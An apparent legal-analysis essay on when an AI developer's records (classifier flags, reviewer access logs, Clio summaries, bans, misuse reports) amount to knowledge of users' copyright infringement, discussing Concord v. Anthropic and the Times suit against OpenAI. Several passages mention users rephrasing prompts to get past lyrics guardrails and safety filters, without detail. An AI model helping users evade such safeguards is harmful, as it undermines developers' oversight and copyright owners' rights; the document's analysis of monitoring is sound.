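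Even a correct flag leaves out much that a court would ask about. The classifier in the example flags an answer that probably contains protected lyrics, but it doesn't identify the song or its owner, and it can't establish whether the user had permission or was making fair use. Someone would have to read the conversation and then look up the rights.

Evidence of how real classifiers perform is patchier than these tidy figures. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic's own classifiers on a random sample of conversations with its Claude chatbot. A Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers treated that score as the correct answer. They then grouped similar conversations and compared each group's average score with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71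 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications, possibly because résumés are full of personal details. They also wrongly flagged people asking security-related programming questions and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 percent of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a group engaged in unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

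These results are two years old, and the "correct" answers came from another model that could also be wrong. They don't supply the error rates the formula needs, but they do show that errors cluster by subject, so several flags on one account may not be independent evidence of misuse. For example, a frequent Dungeons & Dragons player could collect dozens of false flags.

### Review and account action

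Users send far more messages than employees could read, so employees can review only a selection. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for some business customers who use its most capable models, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for particular reasons, such as a flag for potential harm, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A plaintiff could use that log to prove that someone at the company opened a particular conversation on a particular day. Without such evidence, courts usually have to infer actual knowledge.

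Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, judge whether the Gemini app's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and look for violations of Google's terms. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor, so the contractor could read a song's lyrics without learning who had asked for them. If a user turns off saved activity, Google stops using new chats to improve its services unless the user submits feedback, but human reviewers may still help check those chats for safety.

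After review, a developer can warn a user, suspend an account or close it. A ban is the clearest sign in the records that the company reached a conclusion about a particular user. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of appeals. For the previous six months, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, about 3 percent of appeals.

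Neither percentage is a classifier's error rate. Anthropic bans accounts for any breach of its terms, including use from countries it does not serve, and only about one banned user in thirty appeals. Someone who has lost years of work has far more reason to appeal than someone who runs large numbers of disposable accounts. The reversals show that Anthropic later judged tens of thousands of its conclusions about particular users to be wrong, or at least no longer wished to stand by them. They don't show how many other users were wrongly banned and did not appeal.

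### Summaries of use

Developers can also learn how people use their products in general without reading individual conversations. In Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, a model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private information. Clio then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private details. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

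Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who use the tool this way can't access raw conversations.

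Such a summary would include the request for the hit song in a group with a title like "find and explain song lyrics" and a percentage beside it. An analyst who read it would gain almost purely general awareness. She would learn that many people ask for lyrics, but not which songs they wanted, who they were or whether the chatbot had complied.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. In another case, the tool led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.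 The same software can therefore give a company either general awareness of misuse or knowledge of particular accounts, depending on how its staff set it up.

Clio finds patterns shared by many conversations, so it is of little use for detecting a single serious act, and it cannot establish that a kind of misuse is absent. Tamkin and colleagues treated its results as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on a Clio group alone.

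Later work has tried to strengthen privacy protection and widen access. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Clio has no such guarantee and relies on its models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that Clio-style summaries can still leak an individual's private details.

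Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot program in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from the spring of 2026. The researchers wrote questions, and a Claude model answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The pilot excluded Anthropic's business and API customers, and employees checked every category by hand before releasing it. Some categories described users breaking the company's rules. Anthropic gave the researchers most of these, withholding or altering only those that explained how people had got around its safeguards. It routinely passes such findings to its own safety team, so a study of how people use a chatbot can alert the developer to misuse that no one set out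 to find.

### Published misuse reports

Developers' reports on accounts they have banned are the most detailed public evidence of what they know. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators start with leads from their own detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public information. They then work out what the account holder was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was.

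Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, investigators linked an account holder to a Russian espionage group. They identified one operator's online handle, the tools the group had built with Claude's help, and more than twenty organizations it had targeted. They also knew that the group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and had spent several days taking apart the design of a drone's vision system. A company that knew this much about a user copying songs could hardly claim ignorance under any of the standards the courts have used.

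Investigations like this are exceptional, and Anthropic described its cases as the most notable rather than typical misuse. The cases also reflect the company's priorities. The report's seven subjects are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Copying books or songs is not among them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concentrates on scams and covert influence operations.

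Staff who are investigating one kind of misuse can come across possible infringement of identifiable works. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-styled expert institute in Israel. The investigators began with AI-generated posts on social media and found a website containing copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI treated the copying as part of a political deception, and its report does not establish that ChatGPT made the copies.

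### Business customers whose data the developer does not store

People often use these models through other companies' products. A law firm or a hospital may not want an AI developer to keep its documents, so OpenAI lets approved API customers choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their prompts and responses out of its abuse monitoring logs. If the request for the song came through such a customer's app, OpenAI's systems could check it for misuse while processing it, but nobody could read the text there later. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. It still keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child abuse. For severe risks, it can also withdraw Zero Data Retention for certain models after notifying the customer, and let its staff read conversations that its classifiers flag.

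Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had previously arranged for no storage. Its reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one will get past the safeguards. Customers who use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services must also accept the storage, but their data stays with the cloud provider.

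OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different design for the same problem. The system looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own equipment, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. When the system finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity, but its staff cannot see the text. In the song example, OpenAI might know that one business customer had triggered a certain type of alert, but only that customer could find out which song and which user were involved. The customer would then hold most of the facts that courts have asked about.

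### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer receives no prompts, outputs or flags from those copies and has no accounts to close. It may see how many people download the model, and it can learn about misuse from news reports, researchers or a copyright owner's letter, but it cannot check a complaint against its own records. Its position resembles Sony's after it sold a Betamax. When a business runs the model for paying customers, that business, rather than the developer, receives their conversations and holds the logs.

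Many developers publish a model's weights and also offer the model through their own chatbot or API. Such a company could learn from its hosted service that the model reproduces a particular song almost word for word. It could then block the song on that service, but it could not change the copies that other people had already downloaded.

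## Have courts treated an AI developer's logs as actual knowledge?

In October 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that music publishers suing Anthropic had adequately alleged that the company had actual knowledge. She relied on their allegations about Anthropic's guardrails, the measures meant to stop its Claude chatbot from reproducing protected lyrics. She had heard no evidence on the point, and Anthropic denied the allegations. Six months earlier, a judge in New York had let similar claims against OpenAI proceed without needing anything from the company's logs.

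### A complaint without an infringing user

Publishing companies from the Universal, Concord and ABKCO groups sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to about 500 songs. Their main claim is direct infringement. They say Anthropic copied the lyrics to train Claude and that Claude copied them again in its answers. They also brought claims for contributory and vicarious infringement, under which the user who asked for the lyrics was the infringer and Anthropic shared responsibility.

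Judge Eumi Lee dismissed both of these secondary claims on 26 March 2025. The complaint reproduced many answers in which Claude had printed the publishers' lyrics, but she wrote that it "does not attribute the prompts to an author," as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic cut down by the judge* (2025). The publishers had described what unidentified users "can" do with Claude without clearly alleging that any of them had done it. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*.

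Without an infringing user, neither claim could succeed. Judge Lee also found that the publishers had not shown that Anthropic knew, or had reason to know, of infringement by anyone else. They had not identified any such infringement, so they had little basis for describing what the company knew about it. She accepted, however, that Anthropic might have a financial interest in such infringement, because it charges for both prompts and answers.

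Anthropic had already agreed to maintain its existing guardrails, which settled the publishers' request for an order against lyrics in Claude's answers. Judge Lee gave the publishers 30 days to amend their complaint. The amended complaint was about 13 pages longer, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Music publishers Concord Music file amended complaint v. Anthropic*, a post on a website that follows AI copyright suits. The added pages alleged that real users had obtained the publishers' lyrics from Claude. The amended complaint also cited the guardrails as evidence of what Anthropic knew.

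### The guardrail allegations

Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the amended claims too. On contributory infringement, it disputed only knowledge, arguing that the publishers had not plausibly alleged that it knew of any specific lyrics Claude had given to users, or of anyone who had prompted for them. She therefore did not need to decide whether those users had infringed or whether Anthropic had materially contributed.

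In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee needed only one of the publishers' five reasons to infer knowledge. That reason consisted of four allegations about Anthropic's guardrails. The publishers alleged that Anthropic introduced guardrails before the suit because it had detected specific instances of Claude reproducing their lyrics. They alleged that it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including infringing ones, while developing and improving the guardrails. They alleged that Anthropic received a notice and became aware of the prompt each time a request for lyrics triggered a guardrail. They also alleged that it studied users' efforts to get around the guardrails and identified cases in which Claude printed the publishers' lyrics anyway.

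The publishers wanted Judge Lee to apply the looser "reason to know" standard. She noted that the standard's status in the Ninth Circuit was unsettled and left the question open, because she thought the publishers' allegations met the stricter test from *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com*. That test requires actual knowledge that specific infringing material is available on the system. On the publishers' allegations, she wrote, Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement by Claude users."

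That sentence restates an allegation, though out of context it reads like a finding of fact. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible. When Anthropic said the allegations were "not true," Judge Lee answered that she had to accept them for now and that the company's version of the facts could be considered later.

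Judge Lee could have demanded more even at that stage. A judge need not accept a legal conclusion presented as a fact, and the allegation that Anthropic "became aware" of each prompt is close to one. It does not specify who received the notice, what the notice contained or whether anyone read it. Treating the allegations as factual was generous to the publishers, though an outsider can seldom describe a company's internal alerts in detail before seeing its records.

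The vicarious claim also survived. Anthropic disputed only whether it had a financial interest, and Judge Lee kept to her earlier view. She added that the publishers' lyrics might plausibly draw customers to Claude. The guardrail allegations played no part in this ruling because vicarious infringement does not require knowledge.

### What the publishers would have had to prove

The publishers gave up both secondary claims in April 2026, after the Supreme Court's decision in Cox, so no jury in this suit will test the allegations (Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026)). But other copyright owners may make similar allegations about other developers, and these would differ greatly in their value as evidence.

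Adopting a guardrail is weak evidence of actual knowledge. A company can build a lyrics filter without having seen any user obtain lyrics, because engineers who know that language models memorize text will expect a chatbot to repeat popular songs. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that the publishers cite an internal Anthropic memo from August 2023 containing the remark that such models "memorize A LOT, like a LOT." A filter built on that understanding reflects general awareness. To prove actual knowledge, the publishers would have needed evidence connecting the guardrail to particular answers, such as a dated message in which an employee named a song that Claude had printed for a user.

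Judge Lee relied on guardrails that Anthropic adopted before the suit, but each side has since taken a position on their timing that weakens its own argument about knowledge. In their later motion on direct infringement and fair use, the publishers argued that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). That makes Anthropic look careless, but it undercuts the inference that early guardrails prove early knowledge. Anthropic responds that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). This response supports the inference, though it makes Anthropic look responsible. The accounts are compatible if Anthropic had weak guardrails before the suit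 and better ones afterwards. In the amended complaint, the publishers had called the early ones "limited."

Collecting prompts and answers would prove that Anthropic possessed the relevant text, but not that it knew what the text contained. In the Napster case, the record industry had to supply lists of works before Napster became responsible for what a search of its index would reveal. An AI developer's store of conversations is far larger than that index, and a song in it may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

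According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers' later filings cite Anthropic's own records as showing that Claude gave users the publishers' lyrics in response to many kinds of request, including translations, chords, homework help and articles written to rank well in search engines. But finding such answers during a lawsuit, when lawyers have a list of songs to search for, does not show that anyone at Anthropic had noticed them earlier. The publishers would have needed to prove that an employee had read the answers, or that a system had identified them and reported the result to someone who could act.

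One piece of the publishers' evidence comes closer to showing that a person read the lyrics to a particular song. They say that a dataset Anthropic used to refine its models, and published on the website Hugging Face, contains prompts asking for lyrics to songs in the suit. They allege that human reviewers chose answers with accurate lyrics and rejected inaccurate ones. If so, the reviewers must have known which songs they were judging. But they were helping to train the model, so their choices would show that people working for Anthropic knew Claude could reproduce those songs, not that anyone knew a customer had obtained the lyrics.

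A notice sent whenever a guardrail is triggered would give more detail than the other allegations, because it could identify the account, the time and perhaps the song. But if Claude refused, the notice records only an attempt. The notices would matter more if the guardrail flagged the conversation but let the answer through, or cut the answer off after several verses. The publishers would therefore have had to show that the guardrail was triggered, what it then did, and that most of the notices were accurate.

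The alleged study of failed guardrails is the strongest of the four because it concerns answers that Claude gave. An analyst who reads a conversation in which a user gets past the filter and receives the full lyrics of a named song knows which song was reproduced, how it happened and probably which account was involved. The publishers would still have had to prove that Anthropic's study examined conversations in that much detail. A Clio-style summary showing that some users evade the lyrics filter would not have been enough.

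Even then, knowledge alone would not have been enough for the claim. Under the test Judge Lee used, the operator must also be able to take simple measures to prevent further damage and must keep providing access to the infringing material. Anthropic did not raise this point, so she did not discuss it. If a developer finds that a certain phrasing gets past its filter and closes the gap the next day, it has a good argument that it took the measure the test requires. If it leaves the gap open for months, it looks more like Napster. In their motion, the publishers say that Claude kept printing some of their lyrics after the suit began, including those of "White Christmas" and "American Girl." Whether that was a failure to act would depend on what Anthropic had noticed and how hard the gap was to close.

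### OpenAI: knowledge without the logs

On 4 April 2025, nine days after Judge Lee dismissed the first complaint against Anthropic, Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss contributory infringement claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs were The New York Times, eight local newspapers led by the New York *Daily News*, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. As a fallback, they argued that if a court found that users, not the companies, directly infringed when ChatGPT reproduced an article, the companies should still be liable for helping them.

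Judge Stein asked for less proof of an infringing user than Judge Lee had. The complaints before him contained numerous examples of ChatGPT reproducing the plaintiffs' articles, including more than 100 pages of them in The Times's case, and alleged "widely publicized" infringement by users. He thought this made it reasonable to expect that evidence of more infringement by users would emerge once the parties exchanged documents. The complaint before Judge Lee was also full of examples, but she dismissed it because the publishers did not say who had typed the prompts. The allegation of publicity may explain some of the difference, but otherwise the two judges disagreed about how much an example proves.

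Judge Stein applied the Second Circuit's "reason to know" standard. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft knew they were training on copyrighted works and knew of the plaintiffs' rights in them. They also pointed to public reports that people were using the companies' products to obtain copyrighted text, and to statements by OpenAI representatives about internal disagreements over copyright. The Times said it had told the companies directly that their tools were infringing its work. Judge Stein concluded that, if these allegations were true, the companies at least had reason to investigate, and that an investigation would have uncovered infringement by users.

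He found further support in the companies' business model. The plaintiffs alleged that training would encode many of their articles in the models and "inevitably" lead the models to display them to users. He compared this to an earlier case against ReDigi, a marketplace for used digital music, in which infringement had been central to the business. He also cited *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a 2024 California ruling on image generators allegedly built to a significant extent on copyrighted works.

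Under the Ninth Circuit's actual-knowledge standard, much of this would be weak evidence. News reports that people can extract articles from ChatGPT establish that some users have infringed, but do not necessarily identify a Times article or a user. The claim that infringement was inevitable concerns users in general and is close to the generalized knowledge that the Fourth Circuit rejected in *BMG*. The Times's own notice is the best evidence, and Judge Stein said it supported an inference of actual knowledge. In California, its strength would depend on its contents. A letter listing particular articles and the prompts that produced them would be far more useful than a general complaint like the one Luvdarts sent to the phone carriers.

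None of the facts he relied on came from logs of users' conversations. Under a reason-to-know standard, a developer can acquire legal knowledge from newspapers and letters, no matter how few conversations it reads. The California publishers needed to describe the inner workings of Anthropic's systems only because Judge Lee held them to the stricter test.

### Why ChatGPT differs from Sony's recorder

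OpenAI and Microsoft argued that the *Sony* protection defeated the claims because language models are capable of substantial lawful uses. Judge Stein rejected this defense at that stage, noting that courts had decided *Sony* and *Grokster*, the 2005 file-sharing case, with evidence before them, while he had only complaints. He also read both decisions as concerning inducement and leaving liability for material contribution open. This reading of *Sony* is doubtful, since the case was decided on constructive knowledge rather than encouragement to copy.

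His comparison of the products is more persuasive. Sony's dealings with a Betamax owner ended at the sale, whereas a chatbot's operator deals with the user throughout. ChatGPT generates each answer on request, on computers that OpenAI runs or rents, so the company's system takes part in making every copy. Because OpenAI receives every prompt, it has a practical way to learn of particular infringements, which Sony did not. It can also record the exchange, refuse the request, change the model or close the account.

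Still, a continuing relationship gives a company only the opportunity to know. The phone carriers in *Luvdarts* had continuing relationships with their customers and won because they did not know which greeting cards people were forwarding. Judge Stein used the relationship to explain why *Sony* did not dispose of the case, but relied on separate facts to find that the companies had reason to know.

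Judge Stein saw a second difference between the Betamax and OpenAI's models. A Betamax came without any programs, so its owner had to find something to copy. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's models already had their articles encoded in them, so the company supplied the work as well as the means of copying it. Judge Stein compared OpenAI to the Kalem Company, which had supplied theaters with its unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur*. The comparison depends on the plaintiffs' evidence that the models hold their articles in a form ordinary users can retrieve.

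### When the plaintiff typed the prompt

Copyright owners who suspect that a chatbot reproduces their work usually test it themselves, which creates a problem for contributory infringement claims. A music publisher that asks Claude for lyrics it owns, or pays an investigator to ask, has permitted the request. When Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the first complaint, it therefore argued that such prompts could not count as infringement by users. She did not decide the point because the complaint left unclear who had entered which prompts.

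The publishers returned to the issue in their March 2026 motion, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), but only for direct infringement. They argued that a defendant who reproduces or displays a protected work to the owner's investigator is liable for doing so. That is sensible when the defendant is accused of copying, because a publisher that lets its investigator ask for lyrics has not thereby licensed Anthropic to copy them. The argument doesn't help with a contributory claim, in which the user is the alleged infringer, because a test that shows Anthropic infringed may be no evidence that the tester did.

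A test may still be circumstantial evidence of what other people did. In a 2018 ruling that the publishers cited, about a device sold by TickBox TV, the court treated an investigator's repeated access to the plaintiffs' works as sufficient evidence that the device's users had obtained them too. How far a judge should rely on that inference depends on whether ordinary users would do what the tester did.

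In *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit refused to draw that inference. West owned the copyright in its printed compilations of court opinions, and Matthew Bender sold discs containing opinions marked with West's page numbers. To reproduce West's arrangement, a user would have had to retrieve the cases one at a time, in West's order, and print each one. West could identify only one person who had done this, its own lawyer. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on the decision, but Judge Stein distinguished it because the news publishers had alleged publicized infringement by real users and supplied many more examples.

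Lyrics are a much easier case than West's compilations, because anyone can ask for a song in one sentence. News articles vary in how easily a user can get the text. In a separate argument over the removal of copyright notices, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the outputs in the complaints either named the articles or came from prompts that quoted substantial portions of them. A reader who already has much of an article has little reason to ask a chatbot for the rest, and a test that quotes that much resembles the work of West's lawyer. But Judge Stein observed that at least two of the five examples from the Center for Investigative Reporting showed how easily a user could infringe.

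Logs can replace this inference with direct evidence, since they show what real users asked for and received, but someone first has to separate the publishers' tests from ordinary use. Law360 reported that in December 2025 Anthropic asked the court to order the publishers to hand over their investigators' prompts and Claude's answers, a request the publishers called overbroad. Without that information, a search of Anthropic's logs for the publishers' songs could turn up the investigators' conversations and make them look like infringement by customers. The same confusion could affect the evidence of knowledge, because a guardrail notice set off by an investigator would show that Anthropic knew about a publisher's test, not about infringement by a customer.

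Separating investigators' requests from users' requests also matters for each song. The publishers say their investigators got Claude to reproduce the lyrics to all 499 songs now in the suit, word for word or nearly so. That may be enough for direct infringement. For contributory infringement, they would have needed evidence that a real user had obtained each song's lyrics, or a judge willing to infer it from the tests. Copyright law sets statutory damages per work, so songs that only investigators had requested could have been excluded from the damages calculation.

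Even a real user may not be an infringer if he never asked for the lyrics. The publishers say that Claude often printed their lyrics when users had requested something else, such as a new song on a given theme. This evidence helps them argue that Anthropic made the copies, but it would have weakened the contributory claim, since it is hard to blame a user for a copy he did not request. The publishers themselves argued that treating users as the infringers would "penalize those users for infringements they never requested and could not control."

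Anthropic argues instead that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the answers in the suit. Now that the publishers have withdrawn their secondary claims, winning this argument could free Anthropic from all liability for Claude's answers, even if its logs showed that real users had obtained the lyrics. Judge Lee heard the parties' motions on 21 October 2026. At a further hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

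## When does a recurring pattern amount to knowledge of a particular infringement?

Suppose a music publisher owns a new hit called "Paper Harbor." On 3 March a chatbot user asks for the full lyrics, and the chatbot prints them. The user has no license and posts them on a website that earns money from advertising. The chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and its developer continues to serve this user. By the end of the month, the developer could hold any of six records relevant to the conversation.

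The table shows whether each record by itself would probably have met the two knowledge standards that courts applied before Cox. New York courts required only "reason to know," while the Ninth and Fourth Circuits required actual knowledge. Since Cox, knowledge alone no longer makes a company a contributory infringer, so "yes" in the table means only that the developer knew.

| Record | What it identifies | Reason to know? | Actual knowledge? |
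|---|---|---|---|
| A statistic that 0.1 percent of conversations ask for song lyrics | No song, user or answer | Probably not | No |
| A count showing that 400 conversations in March asked for "Paper Harbor" | The song | Probably, if the developer knows that the song is under copyright and that its chatbot often complies | Probably not |
| A classifier's flag on the user's conversation, which nobody has reviewed | The conversation and the account | Only if such flags are usually right | No |
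| An automatic match between the chatbot's answer and a song in a catalog of registered works | The song, its owner, the conversation and the account | Yes | Unsettled; probably not until a person learns of it |
| The conversation, after an employee has read it | The conversation, the account and usually the song | Usually | Of the copying, yes; of its unlawfulness, only sometimes |
| The publisher's notice, which the developer has matched to the conversation and the account | All of these, with the owner's statement that the copy is unlawful | Yes | Usually |

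### Percentages and song titles

The 0.1 percent figure means 10,000 requests for lyrics a day. Some of these people want a hymn that has long been out of copyright, some wrote the song themselves, and the chatbot refuses others. Suppose that only one request in a hundred leads to infringement, and that the requests are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* requests leads to infringement is then

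1 − 0.99ⁿ

which passes 99.99 percent after 1,000 requests, or less than three hours of traffic. The chance for any one conversation is still 1 percent. The developer can therefore be practically certain that some users infringed on 3 March and have almost no reason to suspect the one who asked for "Paper Harbor."

YouTube faced far more damaging figures when Viacom, a media company, sued it in 2007. The English Premier League and other rights owners soon sued too, and the suits covered about 79,000 video clips. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material. Credit Suisse, which advised Google on its purchase of YouTube, was said to have estimated that more than 60 percent of the site's content was "premium" copyrighted material and that owners had authorized only a tenth of that. By the bank's estimate, more than half of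 the site's content was there without permission.

In the Second Circuit's *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), Judge Cabranes held that these estimates were not enough by themselves for a jury to find that YouTube knew of particular infringements, even though they implied that most clips on the site were unauthorized.

He based his reasoning on the statute YouTube was using as a defense. Under Section 512(c), a safe harbor that Congress added to the Copyright Act in 1998, an online service owes no damages for infringing material its users store on its system if it meets certain conditions. The service must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and must remove material promptly after a proper notice from the owner. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It also loses the protection if it knows that material is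 infringing, or is aware of facts that make this apparent, and does not quickly remove it. Cabranes reasoned that a service can remove material quickly only if it knows which material to remove.

Lawyers call awareness of such facts "red flag" knowledge. Viacom argued that it must be less specific than actual knowledge, because otherwise Congress would have had no reason to mention it separately. Cabranes disagreed, holding that both kinds of knowledge concern particular clips. A service has actual knowledge if it believed that a particular clip was infringing, and red flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made the clip's infringement obvious to a reasonable person, whether or not the service itself believed the clip was infringing.

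YouTube's internal emails were better evidence of knowledge than its statistics. In 2005 one founder, Chad Hurley, wanted to reject a set of beer commercials, and another, Steve Chen, asked to leave them up for another week or two. When Hurley worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, Chen answered that at worst they would get a lawyer's letter and then take the clip down. Cabranes thought a jury could find actual knowledge in messages like these, so he sent the case back to the trial judge, but he said the messages counted only if they concerned clips in the suit. A publisher suing over 499 songs would likewise need evidence of knowledge for each song.

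The closest precedent for a count by song title is Judge Stanton's second ruling in *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2013). In March 2006, YouTube co-founder Jawed Karim had reported that clips of *Family Guy*, *South Park* and other named shows "can still be found" on the site and had called such content "blatantly illegal." Judge Stanton held that this was not knowledge of any clip in the suit. By Viacom's own evidence, YouTube had more than 450 clips of those shows at the time, and Karim had not written down which ones he saw. Someone would have had to review every clip to find them, and under section 512(m) the safe harbor does not depend on a service monitoring its users or looking for infringement.

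Like Karim's report, the developer's count of 400 requests for "Paper Harbor" identifies a work but no particular copy. In some ways the count is weaker evidence, because Karim had apparently watched infringing clips, whereas the count records only what people asked for, and the chatbot may have refused every request. Viacom conceded in 2013 that neither side had viewing or other records that would show which clips YouTube's executives had known about. An AI developer that still has its logs, by contrast, can search for the title, open the 400 conversations and see what the chatbot printed in each. Being able to search makes the developer's inaction harder to excuse under "reason to know," but it makes little difference under the actual-knowledge standard, since the developer learns about the conversations only when it makes the search.

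*Viacom* decided when YouTube would lose its safe harbor defense. Losing that defense does not make a company liable, so the case does not directly settle what counts as knowledge for contributory infringement. New York's ordinary standard was looser than the safe harbor's, and under that standard YouTube's 75 to 80 percent might well have been a reason to investigate. The 0.1 percent figure is weaker in every respect, and the owner of "Paper Harbor" could not connect it to his song without other evidence, such as an earlier complaint.

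### Does the safe harbor cover a chatbot's answers?

Section 512(c) would help the developer a great deal, because the developer could then rely on Stanton's ruling that a service need not look for infringement. But the section protects a service only from claims over infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user." Someone who uploads a scanned songbook to a chatbot's file storage has stored it much as a YouTube user stores a video, whereas the user who wanted "Paper Harbor" supplied only a question, and the song came from the model.

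The developer could reply that Cabranes interpreted storage broadly, holding that the safe harbor also covered the software that converted YouTube's videos to a standard format, played them back and suggested related ones. A chatbot likewise saves its answers in the user's account so that the user can return to them. The weakness of this argument is that YouTube's software processed a file the user had already supplied, whereas a chatbot generates the answers it saves.

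Lin and Guan (2025) conclude in *From safe harbours to AI harbours* that the 1998 law fits generative AI badly because Congress had passive hosts in mind, while AI providers help produce what users receive. Notice and takedown also depends on a file staying in one place. A chatbot writes its answer on the spot and delivers it privately, so the publisher of "Paper Harbor" might never see the copy and would have no address to put in a notice. Lin and Guan propose a new safe harbor with separate duties for the companies that supply training data, build models and offer them to the public.

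An article in the National Law Review supports their view by looking at the user's role. It cites the U.S. Copyright Office, which has compared a person who prompts an AI system to someone who hires an artist and gives general instructions. If that comparison holds, the model's answer is not wholly "at the direction of a user." The comparison fits a request for a new song in a certain style better than a request for the exact words of "Paper Harbor," because the second request already determines the output.

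Even services that store users' own uploads can lose the protection by reviewing them. In the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), 337 of a photographer's pictures were offered for sale on Shutterstock, a stock photo marketplace, after three contributors uploaded them without his permission. Shutterstock's staff check every image before it appears, for 10 to 20 seconds on average. The judges left two questions for trial: whether the site still stored the pictures at its users' direction, and whether it had the right and ability to control the infringement. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Limits of Safe Harbor* (2026), a law firm's note, a platform may lose the protection if its review is "manual, substantive, and discretionary." People review few chatbot answers before users see them, but the developer shapes every answer by training the model, which is arguably a deeper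 involvement than briefly checking a photograph.

The safe harbor therefore probably does not cover the answer that contained "Paper Harbor," though a court could disagree. Without the safe harbor, the developer could rely only on the ordinary rules on knowledge. It still would not have to search for infringement it did not know about under the Ninth and Fourth Circuits' standards, but it might under a "reason to know" standard.

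### Records that nobody has read

Unlike the statistic, the flag and the automatic match concern the specific conversation in which the infringement happened, and the match also identifies the song. But a record can identify an infringement precisely without anyone at the company being aware of it.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a pension case. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of the company's retirement plans, saying that they had put too much money into hedge funds and private equity. Under the federal pension statute, a worker usually has six years to sue, but only three after gaining "actual knowledge" of the breach. Intel had emailed Sulyma links to documents describing the investments, and its records showed that he had visited the website hosting them many times. He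 testified that he did not remember reading the documents and had not known about the hedge funds.

The Court ruled unanimously for Sulyma. It held that a person has actual knowledge of a fact only if he is aware of it, and that he is not aware of a fact he has never learned, "however close at hand the fact might be." Intel's managers had argued that he "had" the knowledge as soon as he held the documents. The Court answered that this would turn actual knowledge into constructive knowledge, which Congress had mentioned in other parts of the same statute but left out of this one.

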